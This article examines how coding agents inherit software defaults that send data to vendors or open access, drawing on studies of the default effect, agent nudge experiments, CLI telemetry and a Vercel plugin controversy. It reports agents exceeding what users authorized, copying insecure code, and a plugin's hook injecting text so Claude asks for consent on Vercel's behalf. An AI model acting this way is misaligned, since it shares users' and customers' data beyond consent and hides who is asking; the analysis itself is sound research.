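# How coding agents inherit software defaults that share data or widen permissions

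## What a default is and how a coding agent inherits one

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Devin, is a language model that edits files, runs commands and installs packages to complete a programming task. A person asks in ordinary words for a feature, such as a login page or a warning when a website crashes, and the agent builds it largely from software that other people wrote. That software comes with many settings already filled in, which neither the user nor the agent chose. Most are harmless, but some send data to another company, and some open a database, a web page or a computer to people or programs that the user never meant to let in.

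A default is the value a program uses for a setting when nobody specifies one. Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, illustrate this with the rounding function in the programming language Python. Given 3.1415 and 2, the function returns 3.14. Given only 3.1415, it rounds to the nearest whole number, because the second number, which sets the number of decimal places, defaults to zero. Larger tools have far more settings with defaults. One classifier in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library (a package of ready-made code), has 14, and a programmer can use it without specifying any of them.

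Makers usually choose defaults to suit common uses, sometimes with little evidence, according to *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021). The study examined 32 numeric defaults that developers of cloud software had later changed. The developers recorded systematic performance tests for nine of them. For ten, they had simply adjusted the old number to stop a failure in live systems. A default is thus the maker's estimate of what a typical customer needs, and a particular customer may have different wishes about data and access.

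Many of the disputed defaults concern telemetry, the data that software sends to its maker about usage or failures. Opt-in telemetry starts only after someone agrees to it, while opt-out telemetry runs until someone turns it off, so people who never learn of the setting send data too.

How much of this a person sees depends on how much the agent does on its own. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ranks coding tools from level 0, which completes a line of code, to level 5, which starts maintenance work on its own. At level 3, the agent runs commands and installs packages while a person supervises the session. At level 4, the person reviews only the finished outcome. At either level, defaults reach a project by three routes.

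### Omission

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent for a notice whenever the site crashes. The agent picks an error-reporting library, here an invented one called Mishap, version 2. Apart from the lines that install and load the library, the code change contains one line:

`mishap.start(project="shop-417")`

The agent has supplied the only value that Mishap cannot run without. When the site starts, Mishap fills in everything else from its own code, and the crash notices work. The full set of values now in force, including those that appear nowhere in the project's own files, is the effective configuration:

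| Setting | Value in force | Where it comes from | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | shop-417 | The code change | Reports reach the right account |
| Destination | Mishap's servers | Default | Reports leave the shop's own computers |
| Attach customer identity | On | Default | Each report carries a shopper's email and IP address |
| Attach form text | Off | Default | What shoppers type stays out of the reports |
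| Usage statistics | On (opt-out) | Default | The maker learns how the shop uses Mishap |
| Error page | On | Default | The site gains a web page that lists recent errors |
| Who may view the error page | Anyone | Default | Outsiders can read it without logging in |
| Maximum reports per minute | 100 | Default | None worth noting |

A programmer reviewing the agent's work normally reads a list of added and removed lines. Seven of the eight values in the table are in Mishap's code, outside that list, and nothing in the added line hints that they exist. To object to the public error page, the reviewer would already have to know that Mishap has one. *Automated System Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2020) describes the same difficulty with the database company's own testing tools, where people found it hard to accept a default that was "not visible in the lines of code being written". The company's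 engineers kept their defaults in a central file because defaults set separately in two parts of a program may differ.

Even a value that appears in the project's files may not be the one in effect. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a fault in LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Users could set how long the library should keep stored answers, and the program read the number and held it in memory, but one storage system always used 60 seconds. No error appeared, because stored answers are supposed to expire. The settings file would have shown the wrong lifetime, so the only way to find the effective configuration is to check the value where the program uses it.

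*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) gives some idea of how often agents are in a position to leave options unset. Of 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) written by agents, 21.8% imported at least one external library, but only 1.3% added a library that the project did not already list. So in established projects, agents mostly write new calls to software that is already there, and a person may have already considered some of its settings. The sample covers only repositories with more than 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, which leaves out most new applications built from scratch, where an agent such as the shop owner's picks every library itself.

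### Copying

Software makers publish example configurations, which are settings files or code snippets for others to copy. Some also offer a setup wizard, a small program that asks a few questions and writes the settings file. The author of an example wants it to work the first time on every reader's machine, and permissive values make that more likely. For example, Mishap's quick-start page might contain `allowed_sites="*"`, where the asterisk lets any other website fetch the shop's error data. The agent pastes the snippet and changes the project name but leaves the asterisk.

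The value is now technically specified, and a careful reviewer could catch it in the code change. But it looks like a deliberate choice, even though neither the user nor the agent chose it.

An agent can also take its example from the project's existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in pairs of repositories that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was on average 35.4% lower when the similar code was insecure. In a second set of tasks, where agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones, insecure neighbors lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4% compared with having no neighbors. When asked to explain the flawed code from the first set, agents said in 76.5% of cases that they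 had followed code elsewhere in the project. When asked to review it for bugs, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. These flaws were programming errors, not settings, so the figures do not apply directly to settings, but they make it doubtful that an agent copies a bad value only because it cannot recognize one.

Agents inherit their own settings in the same way. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examines 3,171 repositories for the files that set an agent's instructions, the outside tools it starts and the permissions it has in advance. People share these files through repositories and marketplaces, so someone who downloads a project can also inherit a stranger's decision about what the agent may do without asking.

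### Upgrading

The third route is an upgrade that changes a default. Suppose version 3 of Mishap starts attaching form text by default. The agent upgrades the library, perhaps to get a security fix. The code change shows the version number going from 2 to 3, but the line that starts Mishap stays the same. From then on, when a page crashes, whatever the shopper had typed goes to Mishap's servers.

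Montandon and colleagues call this a default argument breaking change, and they ran a short program to show how large the effect can be. The program sorts newsgroup posts by topic and leaves the classifier's settings at their defaults. Its accuracy rose from 0.05 under scikit-learn 0.21 to 0.82 under version 0.22, with no change to the code. The new default was clearly better, as many are. The researchers found 93 such changes in three data-science libraries. Of the programs that used scikit-learn, 35% relied on at least one of the affected defaults, compared with 0.13% for the numerical library NumPy. In npm, the main package collection for JavaScript, *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) reports 203 cases in which developers changed what happens when a value is missing.

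Version numbers are meant to warn of changes that can break existing programs, but Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a review of 97 studies, that developers often don't follow this convention. Release notes are a better source where they exist. For example, scikit-learn's notes for *Version 1.9.dev0* (2026) list a change to one model's default scoring method two versions before it takes effect.

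Agents do not reliably read such notes. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 203 real upgrades. Depending on the combination, agents consulted documentation, release notes or migration guides in 18 to 120 of the 203 runs; they relied mainly on inspecting local code and running tests. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested two low-priced models on repairs after an upgrade had changed a library's behavior. One model read neither the library's documentation nor its code in 61.3% of runs, the other in 83.0%. Reading everything that had changed was hardly practical, since the median difference between the old and new versions was 115,866 lines. Each of these runs began with a failing test and its error message, whereas a library that starts sending form text to its maker might not cause any test to fail.

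### Data leaving and access widening

The settings in the Mishap table do two kinds of harm. Some send data out, as when the library attaches a shopper's email address to every report it sends to a recipient its maker chose. Others widen access, as with the public error page, where no data leaves until somebody finds the page. Wider access may let in outsiders, other programs, or the agent itself if the setting concerns its own permissions, and it may let them change things as well as read them.

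Defaults that share data and defaults that widen permissions differ in how easily they can be detected and repaired. Shared data shows up in network traffic during ordinary use, if someone looks, but the owner cannot retrieve it. Widened access produces no traffic until someone uses it, and although the owner can close it quickly, they may never learn who used it before then. One setting can do both kinds of harm, since a public page of errors can also expose customers' data.

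### Exceeding what the user authorized

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), count a release or modification of information as unauthorized when it happens "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information". The shop owner asked for crash notices and presumably accepts whatever they require, but they do not require a page where strangers can read the shop's errors. The agent acted on the owner's behalf, and the result went beyond what the owner had authorized. In that sense the agent misbehaved, even if neither it nor Mishap's maker intended any harm.

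The owner never mentioned error pages or email addresses, and silence is weak evidence that they did or didn't want a setting. An owner who would gladly have agreed to it has no complaint. The public page is an easy case. Usage statistics about the library are harder, because many owners would not mind them and some would mind a lot. Shoppers also have an interest, because the reports include their addresses, and they took no part in the conversation.

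Inherited defaults differ from malicious packages and prompt injection, which are better-known dangers. A malicious package contains code that an attacker wrote to do damage; some attackers register package names that language models tend to invent, and wait for an agent to install one. In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material the agent will read, such as a project's description file. An inherited default can cause harm even when an honest product works as its maker designed it, so defenses that search for hostile code or text won't detect it. OpenSourceMalware's *Security Anti-Patterns Caused by AI Coding Tools* (2026) makes this point about configuration flaws in agent-built applications, and compares them to the factory passwords that manufacturers leave in devices, a weakness that attackers exploit but did not create. Sun and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from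 their experiments, but observe that an attacker who planted insecure code for agents to imitate would exploit the same habit of copying.

### Fail-safe defaults

Security engineers have had a rule for half a century that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "fail-safe defaults" in their 1975 paper, where it is one of eight design principles, and they credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that if a system refuses by default and its designer forgets to permit something, a legitimate user will be refused and complain, so the mistake is soon found. If the system permits by default and the designer forgets to forbid something, everyone who should have access still has it, and the error "may go unnoticed in normal use".

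If Mishap had closed its error page by default, the shop owner would have found it locked on the first visit and asked the agent to open it, ideally only to the owner. Because the page is open to anyone, the owner can view it without trouble and has no reason to ask the agent about access. Opt-in telemetry applies the same reasoning to data that software sends out, though Saltzer and Schroeder wrote only about access.

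They add that their principles work best as warnings, not absolute rules. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that denying access may not be the safe choice for cars, planes and other connected machines. That concern hardly applies to an online shop's error page, because locking it takes only a minute of the owner's time.

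## Why people and agents leave defaults in place

Poor defaults do harm largely because whoever receives them usually leaves them in place without checking whether they fit. People are more likely to end up with an option when someone has preselected it for them. Psychologists call this the default effect and have studied it for decades in pension plans, organ donation and privacy notices. Researchers have recently begun running similar experiments on language-model agents.

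### Effort, endorsement and the reference point

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three likely reasons why people keep defaults, one of which is effort. A person may check only whether the default is good enough, without comparing it with every alternative, and switching can also take work. In Chile, where people are organ donors unless they opt out, the government made opting out much harder when it replaced a checkbox with a notarized statement.

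Another cause is implied endorsement, where people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Defaults have less influence on people who suspect that the designer's aims differ from their own. The last cause is that people use the default as a reference point, treating it as something they already have and judging the alternatives as departures from it. Because losses usually weigh more than equal gains, people are reluctant to give up the default.

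All three explanations could apply to Mishap, an invented error-reporting library. Suppose the shop owner learns that Mishap attaches shoppers' email addresses to crash reports. The owner might leave that setting on because turning it off means searching the manual, because the owner assumes Mishap's makers know what a crash report needs, or because reports without addresses now seem incomplete.

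Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each published experiment would trigger each cause. Experiments that scored high on endorsement or on the reference point tended to have larger default effects, while effort made no measurable difference. But effort remains a plausible cause, because the scores were rough and few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) also pooled studies of interventions that made a behavior easier or harder, and the interventions that acted on effort had the largest average effect of six types.

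### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no outcomes, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 datasets, statistically indistinguishable from zero in ten, and negative in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices.

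Three years later, researchers disputed how well nudges work. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any option, and defaults are one kind. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and calculated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) argued that publication bias accounted for most of this effect. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures, so an average of published studies comes out too high. After a statistical correction for this bias, the average fell to 0.04. A second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), also disputed the original interpretation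 of the data.

After the correction, the evidence for defaults was somewhat stronger than for other nudges. Mertens and colleagues class defaults as "structure" interventions, a group whose average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12. Maier and colleagues consider the evidence on this group inconclusive. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the corrected average was 0.23. They found strong evidence against any average effect for nudges that only provide information.

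The correction models assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects were positive, so under this assumption most of the nudges that backfired were never published. But perhaps most nudges do a little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published data fit both accounts. Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This is limited support for the second account, because the positive values in any set of numbers spread around zero have a positive average.

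Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for publication bias among their studies. They estimated that eight studies were missing and that adding them would raise the average from 0.68 to 0.80, but they advised caution because one of their tests can mislead when results vary this much. The average is therefore uncertain, and it is of limited use for predicting the effect of any particular default because the effects differ so widely.

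### Consent to contact and tracking

A much-cited privacy experiment shows how easily the effect of a default gets mixed up with the effect of wording. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 people in an online panel whether they would accept invitations to further health surveys. Each person saw one of four checkboxes, and these shares agreed to be contacted:

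| Wording of the box | Doing nothing means no contact | Doing nothing means contact |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | 48.2% (box empty) | 73.8% (box ticked) |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | 69.2% (box ticked) | 96.3% (box empty) |

The usual comparison is between the two unchecked boxes, 48.2% for opt-in and 96.3% for opt-out, which differ in both wording and default. With the wording held constant, the default accounts for about 26 or 27 points of the 48.1-point difference, and the wording accounts for the rest.

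In a second experiment, 235 people chose between "yes" and "no" buttons, with either one or neither preselected. With the positive wording and no default, 88.5% agreed to further contact. Preselecting "yes" made almost no difference (89.2%), but preselecting "no" cut agreement to 59.9%. The "no" default kept many people who were happy to hear from the researchers from saying so, which means an opt-in default can misrepresent people's wishes too.

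The second experiment has not held up well. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication with 1,920 participants, in which 60.5% agreed under opt-out and 61.1% under opt-in. Wording had a much larger effect, with 91.7% agreeing with the positive version and 28.9% with the negative one. The opt-out default raised agreement slightly when the wording was positive, from 88.6% to 93.1%, but lowered it when the wording was negative. The original experiment had only about 39 people per version, so its large default effect may have been partly due to chance. The default did affect the same 1,920 people's answers about organ donation, where 73.5% agreed under opt-out and 62.5% under opt-in. An earlier study had found a larger gap, with 82% and 42%.

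Defaults have a much stronger effect when the question interrupts people who are trying to do something else. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one of its three experiments, some notices listed the purposes of tracking, or the companies involved, with a checkbox for each. When all the boxes were ticked in advance, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When the boxes were empty, fewer than 0.1% did so, and only 1 to 4% allowed at least one purpose or company.

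Most visitors ignored the notices. Among those who accepted or declined every purpose, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Utz and colleagues compared these figures with about three million records from 2,000 websites that used Cookiebot, a commercial consent service. In those records, the shares were 98.84% and 5.59%. The Cookiebot comparison is observational, so the sites that ticked the boxes may have differed from the others in other ways. But it uses routine records from live websites, which makes it less vulnerable to the publication bias that affects research on nudges.

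Visitors typically spent seven or eight seconds on these detailed notices before submitting them. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on a notice said they did so because it annoyed them. Many visitors thus ticked boxes mainly so they could read the page. Someone who installs an error-reporting library similarly wants crash notices and finds the other settings a distraction.

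### Developers and advertising libraries

Configuring software is part of a professional programmer's job, so programmers might take more care with defaults. The best evidence on this comes from mobile advertising. About 77% of free Android apps contain an advertising library, according to Tahaei, Ramokapane and colleagues (2022) in *Charting App Developers' Journey Through Privacy Regulation Features in Ad Networks*. The advertising networks behind these libraries collect data about the apps' users and give developers settings to limit this collection.

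Mhaidli, Zou and Schaub (2019, *We Can't Live Without Them!*) surveyed and interviewed developers who worked alone or in small companies. These developers talked about optimizing for profit or for their users' well-being, but they largely kept the ad networks' default configurations and did not consider themselves responsible for the risks to users. The networks, however, hold developers responsible. Tahaei and Vaniea (2021, *Developers Are Responsible*) reviewed the guidance pages of four popular ad networks with a senior Android developer and found that the pages focus on legal compliance and leave the decisions to developers. The default may go unreviewed if each side considers the other responsible.

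Spelling out the privacy consequences of a choice can change what developers choose. *Deciding on Personalized Ads* (Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea, 2021) tested six ways of presenting developers with the choice between personalized and non-personalized ads. Developers were 11.06 times more likely to choose non-personalized ads when the options spelled out the consequences for privacy than when the options did not mention privacy, according to a project summary in CPS-VO's *Governance for Big Data* (2021). The developers said they weighed revenue, their users' privacy and how relevant the ads would be.

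This experiment varied the wording of a visible choice, not the default, so it doesn't show how often developers keep a default. But it suggests that many developers who keep a data-sharing default have never compared it with the alternative. Others may keep it because it earns them more money. In both cases, the developer decides whether to share the app users' data, whereas visitors to a website with a cookie notice decide about their own.

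### Agents offered a default basket

An agent that takes over the developer's work does not get bored or annoyed, but it may still be subject to the default effect. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested this with a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player sees a table of baskets and a list of what each kind of prize is worth in that round. The number of prizes in each basket is hidden, and the player loses two points for each number uncovered. The aim is to pick a valuable basket without giving up too many points to uncover numbers.

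In half of the rounds, the game first offers a default basket, which the player can accept or decline. The default is always the basket with the most prizes in total, whatever those prizes are worth in that round. It is therefore a good guess made without knowing what the player values, and in that respect it resembles a software maker's default.

People chose that basket an estimated 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. The offer had a larger effect on several of the eight models. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the basket almost every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at about 90%, did not differ significantly from people. The researchers also told the models to reason step by step and showed them examples of human play. Both changed the models' choices somewhat, but neither removed their sensitivity to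 nudges.

Accepting the default was a good strategy, however. Without the offer, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points, below the 150 expected from choosing at random, largely because it used so many points to uncover numbers. With the offer, it averaged about 180, and people improved from 161 to 175. The best achievable average was about 184, so a model that always accepted fell only four points short. Uncovering two numbers used up that many points, so looking before accepting could hardly have helped.

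The models also took poor advice too readily. In another version, the game suggested a randomly chosen basket at the start and uncovered its largest number for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time. Every model took it in at least 62% of rounds, with Claude 3 Haiku taking it in 99%, and every model earned less than people did. So the fact that the models accepted the default basket is not good evidence that they had recognized it as a good guess.

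### Agents shopping for groceries

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than the now-old ones in the basket game, in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. A GUI agent operates a graphical interface much as a person does, by reading the screen and clicking. The researchers had 3,600 such agents, based on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, shop for a dinner with friends in a simulated online supermarket. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta, for a total of 21,600 choices across all agents.

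A third of the agents saw a shop with no nudge. Another third saw one product in each pair already selected. The rest saw a notice on one product in each pair saying it had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half of the agents in each group ran with reasoning turned off and half with it set to high. The researchers also switched which product was nudged for half of the agents, so that if a nudge had no effect, agents would choose the nudged product 50% of the time.

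| Shop | Favored product chosen, no reasoning | Favored product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | about 92% | about 86% |
| Customer-satisfaction notice | about 96% | about 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues tested two nudges, a preselected product and a notice, on six models. All six responded to both, and more strongly than the people in the experiment on which the study was based. Reasoning weakened the effect of the preselected product but slightly strengthened the effect of the notice.

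The averages combine very different results from individual models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer affected its choices. With the same setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the preselected product every time. Reasoning generally weakened the default's effect more in larger models, but the researchers had not predicted this pattern and regard it as tentative.

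The agents had little reason to change the preselected milk, because the user asked them to select their "preferred product" and said nothing about taste, price or diet. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on human self-regulation, reports that whether a nudge works on people depends on whether they already wanted the option. An agent can rely only on what the user has told it or what it can guess. The results might have been quite different if the user had asked for oat milk.

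Neither experiment showed why the models behave this way. Cherep and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that models may acquire when developers train them on human feedback. Halimeh and colleagues also mention shortcuts learned from training data. Of the three explanations for why people keep defaults, implied endorsement applies most easily to models, because a model can treat a preselected option as advice without disliking effort or fearing loss. The strong response to the customer-satisfaction notice is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

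### From visible choices to hidden settings

In the supermarket, the screen showed both products and which one was preselected, so the 92% is not an estimate of how often coding agents keep software defaults. When an agent writes the single line that starts Mishap, nothing on the screen indicates that there is an error page or a choice about who may see it. Even an agent with no bias toward defaults would leave the page public if it didn't know the setting existed.

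The remedy may also differ. Reasoning helped some of the shopping agents because they had two products to compare. An agent dealing with a hidden setting must first remember that the setting exists or look it up, so more reasoning helps only if it leads the agent to do one of these. The upgrade tests by Luo and colleagues showed that agents often don't look.

An agent that clicks through a setup wizard with "share usage data" already ticked is in much the same situation as the shopping agents in the supermarket. An example configuration differs a little because its values are visible but nothing marks them as defaults. A comment beside a value, such as "recommended for most users", may work more like the customer-satisfaction notice, which high reasoning made slightly more persuasive. This is a guess, since neither experiment involved code.

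Keeping a default is often the right decision, too. The people who maintain a library usually know more than an agent about how long it should wait for a reply or how many reports it can send per minute. Checking a setting makes sense when the expected harm of leaving it alone outweighs the effort of checking. The expected harm is the chance that the default is wrong for this user multiplied by the damage it would then do. In the basket game, checking was almost never worthwhile. Mishap's limit of 100 reports per minute is similar because it is probably fine and would do little damage if it weren't.

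An agent has less reason to accept the default for the public error page. Mishap's maintainers know how their software works, but they don't know who the shop owner wants to see the page. A mistake could expose customers' data, and an agent can check the manual in seconds. The default for usage statistics raises a further problem because it benefits the software's maker, whereas whoever chose the default in the basket game gained nothing when the player accepted it. People give less weight to defaults from designers they distrust, but neither agent experiment varied who had set the default, so it is unclear whether agents do the same.

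A more direct test would use matched pairs, as Sun and colleagues did with repositories. Researchers could write two versions of a library, one that attaches customers' identities to error reports by default and one that doesn't, and ask agents to install each for the same shop. Both installations should end up with the same setting if the agents weighed it, but each would keep its library's default if the agents merely inherited it. Repeating the test with the setting described on the library's quick-start page would show whether agents keep such defaults because they don't know about them or because they accept them.

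## Usage data sent by developer tools and agent plugins

Coding agents do much of their work through command-line tools, which are programs operated by typing commands. Many of these tools send usage data to their makers unless someone turns this off. The data may range from a weekly count of errors to the full text of every command.

### How a command becomes an event

GitHub CLI lets people and agents work with GitHub by typing commands. It started sending usage data with version 2.91.0, which GitHub (2026) announced on April 22. This included data from people who upgraded to that version, unless they opted out.

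The tool records each use as one or more events, which are short lists of named fields. In GitHub's example, a command that installs a skill, a set of instructions for a coding agent, produces two events. One contains the command, the names of its options, the time, the tool's version and some details of the computer. The other adds the skill's name and the repository it came from, which the tool includes because that repository is public. Both events have an `agent` field, which is empty in the example. GitHub cites agents' growing use of the tool as a reason for collecting data.

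The two events also share an invocation ID, which shows that they came from a single command, and a device ID, which identifies the computer. As long as the device ID stays the same, GitHub can use it to combine that computer's commands into one history. GitHub calls the data "pseudonymous" because the ID replaces a name but still links the records. If any record reveals who the user is, the whole history becomes personal data.

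The table below compares GitHub CLI with three other tools. Its sources are *Telemetry* by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps; dbt Labs' *dbt Wizard CLI data use and telemetry*, which covers an AI agent for data work; and the documentation of Go, a programming language developed mainly at Google.

| Tool | Sends data by default | Main content | Identifiers | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
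| GitHub CLI | Yes | Commands, option names, system details | Device, invocation | `GH_TELEMETRY=false`, `DO_NOT_TRACK=true` or a saved setting |
| Vercel CLI | Yes | Commands, arguments, system details | Session, invocation, user, team, project | `VERCEL_TELEMETRY_DISABLED=1` or a saved setting |
| dbt Wizard CLI | Yes | Model, token counts, timing, names of the tools the agent used | Hashed (scrambled) identifiers | `DO_NOT_TRACK=1`, `DBT_SEND_ANONYMOUS_USAGE_STATS=false` or a saved setting |
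| Go's own tools | No | Weekly counts of approved events | None in the published design | Already off; `go telemetry on` starts it |

Three of the four send data by default, but they send different things. Vercel CLI includes account identifiers, so Vercel can tell which customer ran each command, but omits file paths, file contents and environment variables. dbt Wizard records which tool its agent used, how long the call took and whether it failed, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. For each error, it records only a class or code. The command-line tool from Railway, another hosting company, sends a shortened version of the error message. Error messages often quote file names or other text from a project, so this field can reveal more than all the system details combined.

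### Turning it off

Users usually turn off telemetry by setting an environment variable, a named value that a program reads from the session in which it starts. Because each maker picks its own name, someone who uses a dozen tools may need to set a dozen variables. `DO_NOT_TRACK` is an informal convention meant to turn off telemetry in all of them at once. GitHub CLI, dbt Wizard and Railway's tool follow it, and Anthropic says its Claude Code does too. Many others don't, and makandra's *How to disable telemetry for various open source tools and libraries* recommends using each tool's own opt-out setting as well. Vercel's page on its command-line tool doesn't mention the convention.

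An environment variable works only where someone has set it, so setting `DO_NOT_TRACK` on a laptop does not affect the cloud machine where an agent runs the same tools. The opt-out may also cover less than its name suggests. In GitHub CLI, it does not apply to extensions (add-ons), which may collect their own data. GitHub CLI has a log mode that prints the data instead of sending it, but this shows only what one command would send in one situation.

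Sometimes a third party changes the default before the user gets the software. heise online's *GitHub CLI introduces default telemetry collection* reports that Arch Linux turned telemetry off in its own package of GitHub CLI 2.91.0. An agent that installs this version can therefore get either default, depending on where it downloads the tool. Techzine's *GitHub CLI now collects usage data by default* relays a complaint that GitHub explained the change mainly in release notes, which agents often skip when they upgrade software.

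Claude Code can export records of its own activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. A project's settings files can turn this export off, but they cannot turn it on or choose where the records go. The settings in a stranger's project therefore cannot make Claude Code export the records to that stranger. This restriction applies only to Claude Code's own export, and a plugin can still send data by itself.

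### The Vercel plugin

Vercel offers a plugin, or add-on, that gives coding agents current advice about its products. It uses hooks, small programs that the agent's software runs automatically at set moments, such as when the agent issues a command. Vercel's launch note describes seven hooks that checked file names, commands, imported libraries and the user's prompts for signs that certain advice might be relevant. The plugin needed access to the agent's commands for this, but it could have done the job without sending them to Vercel.

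In April 2026, a developer who posts as akshay2603 reported that Vercel received by default the full text of every shell command the agent ran, including any file paths, project names and names of environment variables. By the developer's account, Vercel also received by default a persistent device identifier that linked the commands from one computer, but it received the text of the user's prompts only if the user agreed.

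andrewqu, a Vercel engineer who had worked on the plugin, confirmed most of this on the forum Hacker News. The plugin collected shell commands and other tool calls unless the user set `VERCEL_PLUGIN_TELEMETRY=off`. The engineer called the data anonymous because the identifier was a random code with no connection to personal information. Others in the discussion pointed out that commands can themselves contain user names, email addresses and passwords. One such command would be enough to identify everything else under the same code.

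Vercel used the agent to ask users for permission to collect their prompts. A hook added instructions to the text Claude was reading, and Claude then asked the user. If the user said yes, Claude recorded the answer by running a shell command, according to a critic. If the user didn't answer, that counted as a no. andrewqu called this "the prompt injection approach" and blamed a limitation of Claude Code, which gave plugins no better way to ask. The developer who had raised the issue agreed that the limitation was real but thought Vercel should not have shipped the plugin with this workaround. Because the question appears as a message from the agent, users may not realize that another company is asking.

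Vercel's question about prompts also made it easy to miss that the company had not asked about commands. One participant defended Vercel for at least seeking consent, assuming the question also covered shell commands, and withdrew the defense when someone explained that it did not. This is only one person's mistake, but that person was reading about the plugin's data collection at the time.

The plugin was active in every project on the computer, so Vercel received commands even from projects that did not use its services. andrewqu said the company wanted to help with new projects too, for instance when someone asks an agent to build a chat app and has not chosen a host. Several users suspected that the real purpose was to have Claude recommend Vercel. Both explanations could be true, since a company may sincerely believe that its product is the best place for a new app.

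Some participants considered this a security problem more than a privacy problem. One had seen Claude Code put a secret value from an environment variable straight into a command, and planned to tell colleagues to treat all secrets on affected computers as compromised. Another replied that anyone who lets an agent read such secrets has already exposed them. There is something to this, since the agent's own provider sees them as well. But the user chose that provider and can require the agent to ask before each command, whereas the plugin passed the commands to a second company without asking. The discussion does not establish how many secrets Vercel received. (A security breach at Vercel in the same month was a separate event.)

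andrewqu argued that without data on which advice appeared too often or went unused, Vercel would have no way to improve the plugin. The developer answered that nobody was asking for zero data. Vercel could make the basic collection opt-in, describe it in plain language and limit it to Vercel projects.

Vercel has since met most of these requests. As of July 29, 2026, according to Vercel, the plugin collects no prompts, shell commands or tool calls. By default, it still sends one event per day to show that someone is using the plugin, and one with the name of each Vercel skill that the agent loads. It now adds its advice automatically only in empty folders and in projects that use Vercel or its software. New projects, the engineer's original concern, are still included. Collection remains opt-out, but users who forget to turn it off now share far less. The plugin has 227,688 installs, according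 to the *Vercel* page in Anthropic's plugin directory.

Telemetry has to be turned off separately in the plugin and in Vercel's command-line tool, so a user who turned it off in one may still be sending data from the other. In April, Vercel's documentation said the command-line tool would not collect file paths or environment variables, but the plugin was sending whole commands that could contain both.

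### Intercepting the agents' own traffic

Most of what is known about telemetry comes from the makers' own descriptions, but Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* examined the traffic directly. Between July and September 2025, the firm ran seven coding agents in a restricted environment and used a program to intercept and decrypt everything they sent. Each agent had to explore a small Flappy Bird game, add a leaderboard with a database, save the changes to a shared repository, upload a test report and try to read cloud credentials.

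Where possible, the firm ran each agent with telemetry refused, then with it allowed, and then with it allowed but blocked on the network.

| Agent | With telemetry allowed | With telemetry refused |
|---|---|---|
| Junie | 6 requests | None noted |
| Gemini CLI | 8 requests | None noted |
| Claude Code | Almost 1,000 requests | None noted |
| Zed | About 5 requests | None noted if refused before the first start; 1 request if refused during setup |
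| Copilot in VS Code | Over 250 requests | 6 requests with no content but a client ID, plus unchanged traffic to another telemetry server |
| Cursor | Many kinds of request | No telemetry switch; its Privacy Mode made no difference to telemetry |
| Codex CLI | No separate telemetry found | No setting found, so not tested |

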